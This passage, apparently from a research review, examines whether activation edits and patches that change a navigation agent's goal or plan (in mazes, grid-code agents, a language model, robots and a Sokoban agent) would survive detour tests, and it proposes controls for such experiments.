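The researcher edited the agent by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The test maze was a cross without locks. The three keys and the gem were each in a different arm, so the agent could go directly to any of them. Without the edit, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. With 4.8 added throughout the fourth layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The gem was the hardest to select in most layers, but an edit to the first layer made the agent take it first 50% of the time.

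These success rates are higher than any reported for the cheese channels, but the cross never required the agent to move away from its target. If the arms are straight, every step from one arm to another, or from the centre out, brings the agent closer to its target. An agent that only headed straight for the green key would have done just as well.

There is still a good reason to expect this edit to pass. Adding the same number everywhere doesn't tell the network where the green key is. The agent has to find the key and the walls from the picture, and it had learned to reach real keys in mazes. The edit seems to change only which key it goes for. According to the researcher, strongly negative activations mark parts of the maze the agent hasn't visited, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. Raising all of them imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is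 gone and the green one is next.

The researcher acknowledges that this explanation doesn't account for the red key. The edit also may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose a target, and at the largest offsets the agent more often collected nothing. A detour version would bend the green key's arm into a hook that leaves the centre on the side away from the key, and put an empty dead end on the side facing the key. A simple control is to remove the blue key and see whether the unedited agent gets the green one.

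A second edit worked by avoidance. The researcher set the activations to zero in three regions of the cross, and the agent went to the fourth every time, though nothing blocked its way into the other three. When the objects changed places, it still avoided the zeroed regions, whichever object was there. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough.

Here three arms are out of bounds, so the agent can only choose the key in the fourth, and it can reach that key without entering the other arms. A harder layout would put the only route to the remaining key through a zeroed region. If the edit only stops the agent from targeting objects in that region, the agent should walk through. If the edit makes the agent avoid the region itself, it should stop at the edge and fail the detour, even though it can reach the same key in the cross. The second outcome is more likely, because the agent was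 found to avoid regions regardless of their contents.

### Other agents, other edits

Attempts to edit more complicated agents have had mixed success. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a search for an internal goal that could be overwritten in an agent trained on *Craftax*, a survival game that involves fighting, navigation and long chains of tasks. The search found reflexes tied to particular goals, which could be partly redirected, but no general goal-directed reasoning. An agent relying on such reflexes would probably fail a detour test unless it had a suitable reflex for getting around that sort of obstacle.

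*Editing the Goal* (2026) describes edits to π0.5, a model that controls a robot according to written instructions. Each time the model chooses actions, the edit changes the activations at the word that names the goal, without changing the text of the instruction. One version replaces these activations with the ones the model computes when the instruction names the other goal. The tester can therefore run a proper control by giving the robot that other instruction, without the edit, and seeing whether it gets round the obstacle.

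Information about the goal may already have spread to other parts of the model by the time the edit takes effect. The study checks for this by also replacing the activations for the whole instruction, and then those for the camera images. If an edit at the goal word alone leaves the old goal in place elsewhere, the robot might reach for the new object when the way is clear but go back to the old one when the way is blocked. An edit that fully replaces the old goal has a reasonable chance of passing, because the robot should then get round an obstacle about as well as it does when given the other instruction.

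*Latent Activation Editing* (2025) changes activations to make teams of robots navigate more safely. Like the cheese vector, this edit doesn't give them a new target, so the test doesn't apply.

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) uses a second network to choose the edit. At every step, this network receives information about each robot, the surroundings and the rest of the team, then picks a number to multiply activations by and a number to add to them inside the original network, which stays fixed. Its designers train it by reward in a simulator. If the robots went round a wall to an edited target, the second network might have found the route and steered them along it step by step. A tester could check this by training the second network with only the positions of the robots and the target, and no information about walls. Any detour would then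 have to come mostly from the original network.

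## Would replacing the stored location of a goal pass?

Some agents store their goal's location as a list of numbers, separate from what they currently see. An experimenter can overwrite this list without changing the rest of the agent. In a well-known 2018 experiment, an agent edited this way went straight to an empty location, but no wall blocked its path, so it did not need to take a detour.

### Grid-like units

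Mammals' brains contain grid cells, each of which fires at regularly spaced points as the animal moves about, forming a hexagonal pattern on the floor. Many neuroscientists suspect that animals use these cells to work out the distance and direction to a remembered place.

*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on an artificial agent. Banino and colleagues first trained a network to keep track of its position in a square arena from its speed and turning. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units came to respond at regularly spaced places without being designed to. Banino and colleagues call the whole layer's activity a grid code, though the layer also includes units that respond to the agent's heading or to nearby walls.

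They then built this network into a larger agent and trained it with rewards to find a goal. The policy network, which chooses the actions, receives the current picture, the last action and reward, and two grid codes. One describes where the agent is now. The other, the goal grid code, is a copy of the code from when the agent last reached the goal, and is all zeros until the agent first gets there.

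### Swapping the code

The substitution took place in a square arena 2.5 metres across with no inner walls. The goal was invisible, so the agent had to find it by exploring. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and was moved to a random place. It had 90 seconds to reach the goal as many times as it could.

After the sixth arrival, Banino and colleagues replaced the goal grid code with one recorded at a random point the agent had visited. The agent went directly to that point and circled it, much as rats circle in a water tank after experimenters remove the hidden platform. Banino and colleagues show the agent's path but give no success rate.

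The circling shows that the new code specified a place, whereas the goal compass in the taxi network specified only a direction of travel. But on an open floor, an agent that was only attracted to that place would also go straight there and stay nearby.

Other results from the arena show how much the agent relies on the goal code. The full agent averaged 289 points per run. A version trained without the goal code averaged about 123, close to the 112 of a standard agent with no location code. Banino and colleagues also trained a version to cope with gaps in the goal code, then silenced a quarter of the code's units. It scored 126 with the most grid-like units silenced and 153 with a random quarter silenced. Silencing a random quarter serves as a sham edit, and the comparison suggests that the grid-like units matter somewhat more than the others.

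### Walls, but with the true code

The same kind of agent also did well among walls, but always with its true goal code. The place-code agent also stores its goal's location, but in units that each respond to a single patch of floor. The standard agent stores no such code. The table gives average scores over 100 runs.

| Setting | Grid-code agent | Place-code agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
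| Several rooms, fixed layout | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 |
| Several rooms, changing doors | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 |
| Linear sunburst maze | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 |

In the maze with changing doors, the doors opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal, so a route that had just worked might be blocked the next time. The grid-code agent's 284 points amount to about 28 arrivals in 90 seconds, compared with nine and five for the other two agents. A professional game player, with far less practice, averaged 240.5 points.

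This is the best evidence that such an agent can get around obstacles to a stored goal, and some of the routes must have led away from the goal at first. But the score combines detours with direct trips, as the average for the maze network does. The goal in these rooms was also a visible object, so an agent that wandered into the right room could have walked up to it without using the code.

The linear sunburst maze is a straightened version of Tolman's. Five parallel corridors lie between the start and the goal, and only one has an open door until the agent first reaches the goal, after which all the doors open. The grid-code agent strongly preferred the corridors that gave the most direct route.

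The double-E maze has a central room with three corridors on each side, one above the other, and a goal at the bottom left or bottom right. During training, Banino and colleagues kept the bottom corridor on each side, the shortest route, closed at both ends and opened only one of the other two at a time. In the test, they opened all the corridors after the agent first reached the goal. The grid-code agent then took the bottom corridor, which it had never seen the inside of, while the place-code agent kept to the longer route it knew.

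Both of these mazes test shortcuts, which an agent under attraction would tend to take too, as in Tolman's original.

The training phase of the double-E maze is more relevant to detours. From the lower part of the central room, the route to either upper corridor leads away from a goal at the bottom. In this phase, when the agents had to take the long route, the grid-code and place-code agents did about equally well, and both did far better than the standard agent. The grid code gave a large advantage as soon as a direct route opened. However, the grid-code and place-code agents had both trained for a billion steps in this maze and may have learned the long route as a habit.

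The reported experiments never combined a substituted code with walls.

### What a straight line leaves out

*Using Grid Cells for Navigation* is a theoretical paper on how a brain could work out the straight line between two places from their grid codes. Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015) call this vector navigation. Grid cells come in groups with different spacings. In the paper's simplest example, the spacings are 50, 30 and 20 centimetres, and the goal is 75 centimetres ahead.

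The group with the 50-centimetre spacing registers only how far the goal lies beyond a multiple of 50 centimetres, which here is 25 centimetres. The other two groups register 15 centimetres beyond a multiple of 30 and 15 centimetres beyond a multiple of 20. Many distances fit each remainder, but 75 centimetres is the only distance under 3 metres that fits all three. Repeating the calculation along a second axis gives the direction.

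The calculation doesn't account for walls, so it can give an agent a straight line across ground it has never crossed, but it can't determine which way around a barrier is open. Bush, Barry and colleagues note that their models "cannot function in isolation" and that an animal following such a line would also have to use what it senses along the way.

Banino and colleagues found signs that their agent computes such a line. They could estimate the straight-line distance and direction to the goal from the activity of the policy network, both in the open arena and among walls. In the arena, the agent navigated to the goal less accurately when these estimates had larger errors, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of about 0.22).

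They also mapped the agent's estimate of future reward across one large maze with doors. Despite the walls, the estimate roughly followed straight-line distance to the goal. An agent that simply moved to the neighbouring square with the highest estimate would be acting under attraction, or close to it.

But this agent chooses its actions using a separate output of the policy network, which could be sensitive to walls even if the reward estimate is not. Banino and colleagues also did not report trying to estimate path distance from the network's activity. The two distances tend to rise and fall together, so finding one in the network doesn't show that the other is missing.

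In *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments*, Edvardsen, Bicanski and Burgess (2019) simulated an animal that uses vector navigation and turns aside from nearby walls. It got back to its nest from all 64 starting points when the obstacles it met slanted across its course, because it could slide along them and still get closer. When the researchers moved the nest a little farther into a cave-like structure, most runs ended with the animal stuck against the outside of the cave. Short bursts of random movement didn't free it, because moving to either side took it farther from the nest.

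Every run succeeded again once the animal could also use a map of places it had visited. When it got stuck, it looked back along the shortest known route from the nest until it found a place it could head for without hitting the wall, and it went there first.

Edvardsen and colleagues also tried their simulated animal in two of the classic mazes. It solved the sunburst maze by vector navigation and random exploration, without the map. For Tolman and Honzik's three-path maze, they concluded that the map alone should be enough.

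A combined test should show whether the policy network supplies anything like that map. If the network only steers away from walls, an agent with a substituted code should slide past a slanted wall but get stuck in a pocket like the one on the grid. If training in rooms with changing doors has taught the network to find ways round obstacles, the agent should leave the pocket. It will probably manage shallow detours, since an agent that got stuck at every closed door could hardly have reached the goal 28 times with changing doors. Its success in deep pockets is harder to predict, partly because it may have met few of them in training.

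The controls are unusually easy to run on this agent if the tester adds walls to the arena with the invisible goal. For the real-target control, the tester puts an actual goal at the place the edit points to and lets the agent find it. The agent then has a true code for that place, and the scene looks the same as in the edited run because the goal is invisible. For a sham edit, the tester can insert a code recorded at the current goal on an earlier visit. A code of zeros gives a baseline for exploration, because during training the code was zeros until the agent found the goal.

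The tester must also stop the agent from storing the old goal's location again if it comes across that goal. In the rooms with a visible goal, the tester would have to remove it. Closing a door after the agent's last visit to the new location would again help show whether the agent is following a remembered route.

### When a place resembles the goal

Bastankhah and colleagues changed how their agents' network represented places, but not how it represented the goal. The agents learned to reach a single goal without external reward, and they represent every place as a list of numbers. The similarity between a place and the goal ranges from 1, when the two lists are identical, to −1, when one is the negative of the other.

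They first moved agents to new starting positions nearer the goal at several stages of training. The agents headed for the closest region with high similarity, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. The researchers then gave a patch of one room in a four-room maze the same representation as the goal. The agent visited that room much more than it otherwise did, and when it reached the real goal, it had often entered the patch on the way.

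When the researchers made the opposite change, giving every place in one room the negative of the goal's representation, the agent avoided that room during and after training and found other routes to the goal. This is evidence that the agent can flexibly find routes around an edited region, but not necessarily that it can make a detour in the sense used here. The four rooms form a square, so the two routes between opposite rooms can be equally direct, and the agent could avoid one room without moving away from the goal.

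Would this kind of pull get an agent round a barrier? The mathematics suggests that it can. Under certain assumptions about training, Bastankhah and colleagues proved that the agent in effect tries to maximise

*s*₀ + *γs*₁ + *γ*²*s*₂ + …

where *s*ₜ is the similarity to the goal of the place it occupies after *t* steps, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less.

Suppose *γ* is 0.9, the edited target has a similarity of 1, and everywhere else has a similarity of 0. An agent that starts *n* steps from the target by the open route, goes there and stays gets a total of 10 × 0.9ⁿ. Behind the plain fence on the grid, *n* is 10 and the total is about 3.5. One square up, *n* is 9 and the total is about 3.9, although that square is farther from the target in a straight line. An agent that had learned these totals would go round the fence.

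But the agent first has to learn routes that suit the new representations. In the experiments with the altered room, it could do this because those representations were in place during training. An agent edited after training has had no chance to learn such routes. A good test would put the altered patch inside a pocket and compare agents that trained with it against agents that encountered it only after training. If only the first group reached the patch, the edit would need further training to make an agent pursue it.

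### An edit that moved nothing

Arghal and colleagues tried to change the goal's location inside GPT-OSS-20B, the language model described earlier as being drawn to a useless key. The model reads the grid as text and chooses one move at a time. It has no separate goal code, but its activations contain information about the goal. A small classifier trained on activations from a middle layer correctly labelled roughly 70% to 75% of squares as wall, open floor, agent or goal. Its prediction of the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It was less accurate at locating walls.

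The researchers used activation patching to change the goal's position, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in where the agent or the goal was. They kept a pair only if the two grids shared no best move and the model chose a best move in each without any edit. A successful patch should therefore have changed the model's move, and poor navigation could not explain a failure.

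They copied activations in four parts of the text: the whole grid, only the squares that differed, the text just before the model began to reason, and the text just after it finished. They tried three layers, one at a time, and copied in both directions within each pair. The model's chosen move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

None of the 456 single-layer patches redirected the model. If the runs were independent, a true success rate much above 0.7% would probably have produced at least one success, but many runs used the same grids, so they were not fully independent. The patches could also have made another move slightly more likely without making it the model's choice. In a control, the researchers patched between runs where the best move should stay the same. The model's choice stayed the same in all 144 cases, so patching didn't disrupt the model.

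A detour test is pointless for such an edit. The edit hasn't made the model head for the edited target at all, so a failure at a fence couldn't distinguish attraction from pursuit.

When Arghal and colleagues patched all the layers at once, at either the text of the grid or the last piece of text before the answer, the move did change every time. These edits could next be tried in a detour test, but the result would need careful interpretation.

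If the editor replaces the activations for the whole grid at every layer with those from another grid, the model has almost nothing left of the original. This is nearly the same as showing it the other grid, so it should solve the detours that it can solve with a real goal. The edit would then have no advantage over changing the text.

Patching just before the answer is worse for this purpose, because it copies a move that the other run has already chosen. To lead the agent round a fence this way, the editor would need a fresh run for every square on the way, each with the goal at the edited target, and those runs would be finding the route instead of the patched run.

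A more informative version would copy only the squares that differ, at every layer, so that the model has to combine the new goal with the walls of its own grid. This test fits even on a 7-by-7 grid with a wall round its edge. For example, the agent could stand two squares to the left of the edited target, with a vertical fence three squares long between them and the real goal to the agent's left. The shortest route to the edited target would then take six steps, starting with two up or two down. Trying to go right, into the fence, would suggest attraction to the edited target, going up or down would suggest pursuit of it, and going left would suggest that the model is still heading for the real goal. The researchers already record the model's next move, so the first step of this test would need no new equipment, but the agent would still have to complete the route.

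### Edits that did move a target

The difference between patching one layer and patching many also appears outside navigation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), replacing one set of activations at a single layer had almost no effect on which answer two language models gave. Replacing it after every remaining layer made both models select the target answer on all 64 prompts.

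*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports similar difficulty in changing an agent's action. Adding a steering vector for a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector of the same size. Replacing all the activations at one layer over the last 12 or so pieces of the agent's written reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. That effect is real but weak for a detour, because if each move independently had a 20.8% chance of following the edit, all three retreating moves needed at the plain fence would succeed less than 1% of the time. Changing the written reasoning had a strong effect, so an edit to activations may have to compete with a plan the agent has already written out.

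*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to editing a goal. It steers a model towards an intended sub-goal in a new context by transplanting activations from another run into the model's attention heads, the parts that retrieve relevant information from earlier text. One kind of transplant changes what a head looks for, another changes what it finds, and a third replaces its output.

These two transplants might perform quite differently at a barrier. If the editor changes only what the head looks for, the model still has to find the new sub-goal in its own context, and it can use the walls described there to work out a route. Replacing the result of that search could give the model a sub-goal chosen without regard to those walls. A tester could compare the two in the same detour layout, after checking that both work without the barrier.

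The clearest robot example is a model told to pick up a banana while researchers try to make it pick up an apple by editing its representations. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes three ways to do this: changing which object the model represents as requested, where it represents the objects in the camera image, or a later representation of where the arm should move. The researchers judged the edits by where the arm would end up after the next group of predicted movements, and compared their effects with that of copying in the full activations from another run.

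Suppose a tester puts a tall box between the arm and the apple. Changing the requested object leaves the model's information about the box intact, so the arm should avoid the box about as well as it does when someone asks for the apple. Changing the image representation is riskier, because activations copied from a scene without the box could remove it from the model's view of the table, and the arm might then hit it. Changing the representation of where the arm should move could also send it straight into the box, if that representation describes the next movement rather than the final destination. The tester would need to let the robot move and choose new movements as it goes, because a correct first movement might take the arm away from the apple.

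*Editing the Goal* already includes suitable sham edits for its π0.5 edits. For the edit that adds a vector at the goal word, the control adds random vectors of the same size. For the edit that copies in activations from the other goal word, the control copies them from a word in the other instruction that doesn't name the goal. Another version of the edit switches off the internal features linked to the old goal word and switches on those linked to the new one, and its control switches on the same number of random features. This version doesn't need a second run with the other instruction while the robot is working, so during a detour the editor can keep supplying the new goal without relying on a second run in which the model has already worked out how to reach it.

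## Would edits to a Sokoban agent's plan pass?

The edits described so far were meant to change an agent's destination. Bush and colleagues changed their agent's planned route but not its targets. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it moves around an 8-by-8 grid, pushing four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Detours are part of ordinary play. To push a box right, the agent must stand to the left of it. If the agent starts between the box and a target on the right, it must first walk around the box, away from the target. The box may also have to move away from a target before reaching it. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on, so it manages many detours when the targets are real.

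### Reading the plan

Unlike the maze network, this agent has a memory. Its network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 activations for every square.

Bush and colleagues read this memory with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Each probe received the 32 activations for one square in one layer. One kind predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

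The probes for box pushes worked best in the middle layer, where their F1 scores were above 0.91 for every direction (1 means no misses and no false alarms). Probes given only the square's visible contents scored 0.31 for "right" and zero for the other directions. So the agent's memory of a square holds information about future box pushes that the square's appearance does not.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes drops a short path that wouldn't work for a longer one that would. This is evidence that the agent forms and evaluates plans. The edits tested whether those plans influence its actions, which is the remaining part of the definition of planning.

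### The rerouting edits

A trained probe contains a list of 32 numbers for each possible answer. Adding the list for "never" to a square's activations shifts them towards the pattern that the probe classifies as "never". Bush and colleagues used these lists to write a different route into the agent's memory.

They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the unedited agent takes the short one. In the first type, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there either way. The edit has two parts:

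- At every step, it adds the "never" list to the squares along the short route.
- It adds a direction list to the first square of the long route, until the agent steps onto that square.

In the second type, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short or a long route. The edit is the same, except that it uses the lists for box pushes and puts the direction list on the box's starting square until the agent pushes the box off it.

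Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Bush and colleagues averaged the results over five separately trained probes and compared them with results from five randomly initialised probes, whose lists they scaled to a similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent rerouted | Same, random probes | Box rerouted | Same, random probes |
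|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes rerouted the agent surprisingly often, but their results varied widely. In layers 2 and 3 the standard deviation was larger than the average, which suggests that one or two of the five probes worked in many levels and the rest in few. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. The trained probes still did far better, except when rerouting boxes in layer 1, where the gap was only about 25 percentage points. Also, 25 designs in eight orientations give less independent evidence than 200 different designs would.

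### Was the long route a detour?

Bush and colleagues designed the levels around route length and don't report how far either route leads away from its end. But if both routes join the same two squares, the long one must contain at least one step away from the end, because *n* = *M* + 2*r*.

The relation doesn't show when the step away from the target comes. If it comes first, the edit supplied the move that an agent merely drawn towards the target would not make. If it comes later, the agent retreated without a direction signal, because the edit marked only the first square of the long route.

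The box edits also involve another kind of detour. The direction signal specifies which way the box should move, but not how the agent should reach the correct side of it. If the agent starts on the wrong side, it has to find its own way round.

The experiment still doesn't test an edited target, because the targets were real and didn't move. A success shows that the agent can reach a real target by a route it would not have chosen, but not that an edit can give it a new destination that it will pursue round obstacles.

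Leaving out the direction signal would be more informative, because the agent would have to find the other route itself. The "never" signals would act like a wall that exists only in the agent's memory. Bush and colleagues included this version in a set of runs that marked zero to three squares of the long route, at various edit strengths. They report that marking more squares helped when the edit was weak but hurt when it was strong, probably because strong edits push the activations outside their normal range. They don't discuss the zero-square runs separately, although those runs matter most for a detour test. If the pattern holds for those runs too, the agent relies on the direction signal mainly when the edit is weak.

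Bush and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the direction signal and removing the "never" signals. Success fell in both types of level, but much more when they were rerouting the agent than when they were rerouting a box. They suggest that the agent plans its own walks largely by avoiding squares marked "never". That makes it more likely that blocking squares is enough to reroute the agent. The box result is less helpful, because once the agent has pushed a box one square along the long route, finishing that route may be the best option left.

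### When a later step changes the first push

Another of their experiments involves something closer to a detour that the agent works out for itself. In these levels, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box onto the nearby target, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can't finish the level. The agent has to push that box out of the way, farther from the nearby target.

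The agent failed all 200 of these levels when it had to move immediately, but solved the vast majority when it had to wait a few steps first. Bush and colleagues then tried to replace the wait with an edit. One version marked only the corridor's entrance, with the direction in which the agent would later enter it, and contained no signal about where to push the box.

In layer 2, this edit was highly successful, whereas marking the box's own direction worked no better than using random probes. The edit changed a later part of the plan, and the agent apparently worked out that the first push had to change too. The new push led away from the nearest target, as Köhler's dog would have had to leave the food in front of her. But the edit helped the agent pursue goals it already had, so this result is evidence about how it plans but doesn't test whether an edit can change its target.

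These levels also show that a detour test should allow time for planning. In a similar set, the agent needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels with a corridor two squares long, but needed three when the corridor was 14 squares long. If an edited agent fails a long detour, the tester should repeat the run with some waiting steps before concluding that the agent is only drawn towards the target and doesn't plan a route to it.

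### Walls that appear during play

Bush and colleagues also added walls after an episode had begun, without editing the agent. In each of five examples, the new wall blocked the route the agent planned to push a box along. Within a few steps, the decoded plan changed to a route around the wall.

In one example, the agent had planned to push a box down to a target. After the wall appeared, it planned to push the box left, down and then right. In another, the new plan was to push the box right, down, left and up, so it would pass the target and come back to it from below. Both new plans include pushes that lead away from the target, so neither attraction nor a learned map of path distances that leaves out the new wall can explain them.

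The examples are qualitative, though. They come from handmade levels, and Bush and colleagues give no success rate. The examples show the decoded plan during the first six steps, not the number of boxes delivered.

Removing a wall had less consistent results. In three of five examples the agent switched to the shorter route this opened, and in two it kept its old plan, like Thorndike's chickens that ignored a shortcut. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent may treat some plans as complete and stop searching. If so, an edit made after that point might have little effect until something blocks the plan.

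### Edits in harder levels

Two further papers study agents of the same design trained for about eight times as long. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited the agent's memory in difficult standard levels and checked whether its next action changed as intended. In the "best case" column below, an edit counts as successful if any of the available alternatives worked.

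| What the edit changed | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent moves next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent fills next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The 7.1% for the agent's own direction is far below the 90% or more in the rerouting experiment, probably in large part because the levels differed. Bush and colleagues used levels that separated walking from pushing boxes, and their edit also blocked the alternative route. In ordinary levels, the agent's moves depend heavily on its plans for the boxes.

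Editing the next target was the closest either team came to moving a destination, and it rarely worked. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that their edits may fail because each changes only one square and leaves contradictory information in the rest of the memory. This edit, like the single-layer patches in the language model, is too weak for a detour test to reveal much.

The agent usually abandoned a poor route once the edit stopped. In a nearly empty level, it followed the edited route for four steps, then worked out a shorter one and took it. So the edit had changed the agent's moves but not its goal. When two routes were equally good, however, a brief edit could determine which one the agent took.

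### How the agent plans round a wall

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read much of the plan without probes. Each layer has 32 activations for every square, and a channel is one of these activations taken across the whole board. In 20 of the agent's 96 channels, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box off that square in a particular direction.

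Editing these channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases. Editing the four channels that hold the next move worked in 99.7% of cases, but in a detour test the editor, rather than the agent, would then be finding the route.

The channels also show how the agent gets round obstacles. The network starts short paths at the boxes and targets and extends them one square at a time, with a bias towards continuing straight. When a path runs into a wall, the wall square gets a negative value, which spreads back along the path and weakens it. A path that branches off earlier can then replace it.

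Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where the first path the network tried ended at a wall. When they made the negative values there positive, the network no longer gave up that path, and the resulting plan went straight through the wall. So the negative values help the agent find a way round. This process doesn't require each step to reduce the straight-line distance to the target.

Their 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 paper describes competing paths that suppress one another until the strongest wins. It also calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

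The agent seems to favour whichever route connects first. This is normally the shortest, but the competition doesn't compare lengths directly. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote parts of two routes into the agent's memory before it started. One route was 13 squares long and the other seven, and each had two squares missing. The agent chose the longer route. When they left three squares out of the longer route and two out of the shorter, it chose the shorter one. The direction signal in Bush and colleagues' experiment may therefore have worked by giving the long route a head start.

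### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave the agent a new target and then required a detour to reach it. The obvious edit is to the eight channels that respond mainly to targets, but this might do little. The network also uses the picture directly to start paths at targets, and every layer receives the picture again on each pass. Changing the encoded picture would be almost the same as drawing a new target on the board.

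Reassigning a box from one real target to another would be easier. Suppose a level is symmetrical about its middle column. One box is at (0, 0), with targets at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A second box is at (0, −2), and the other two boxes are already on targets, out of the way. The agent starts at (0, 2). It can solve the level by pushing the first box to either target and the second box to the other, and both solutions are equally long.

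The tester adds the "right" signal to the first box's square until the decoded plan leads to the right-hand target. Before the agent reaches the box, the tester stops the edit and adds walls at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The agent can no longer push the box left or right, so it has to push the box up or down first, which increases the box's straight-line distance to either target from 2 to about 2.24. The shortest route to either target now takes four pushes instead of two.

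The next push shows whether the reassignment has lasted. The box is on a square that the tester never edited, and the agent can push it left or right. The tester then repeats the run with a "left" signal. This agent always takes its most likely action, so if the edit has no lasting effect, the box should go to the same side both times.

| What happens after the walls appear | Reading |
|---|---|
| The box goes to the right after a "right" edit and to the left after a "left" edit | The new assignment survived the loss of its route |
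| The box goes to the same target after either edit | The edit wrote a route, and the assignment disappeared with it |
| The agent keeps trying to push the box into a wall | The agent is following the edited direction without replanning |

The second result seems quite likely. The known part of the plan consists of directions on squares, and neither team reports finding a separate record of which box belongs to which target. So once the walls break the path, the agent may connect the box to whichever target a new path reaches first.

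The plan for the second box could also preserve the assignment. If the agent already plans to take that box to the left-hand target, the first box has to go to the right-hand one. Bush and colleagues saw plans change in this way when two boxes were heading for the same target. The tester should therefore decode the plans for both boxes before adding the walls.

For the real-target control, the tester can put the second box on the left-hand target beforehand, so the first box has to go to the right. For the sham edit, the tester can use a randomly initialised probe. The tester also needs many different layouts, because Taufeeque and colleagues found that slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changed the agent's plan for no apparent reason. Layouts should be about the size of the training levels, since on a 40-by-40 board the agent's plans faded after 10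 to 15 squares.

A second version would force the agent, rather than the box, to retreat. The box could have a clear path to the right, but the agent would start to the right of the box, and walls would make it a long walk to the left side. The agent could push the box left immediately. If the tester keeps the "right" signal on the box's square and the agent walks all the way round to push the box right, the agent has found that route itself, because the signal only specifies which way the box should go.
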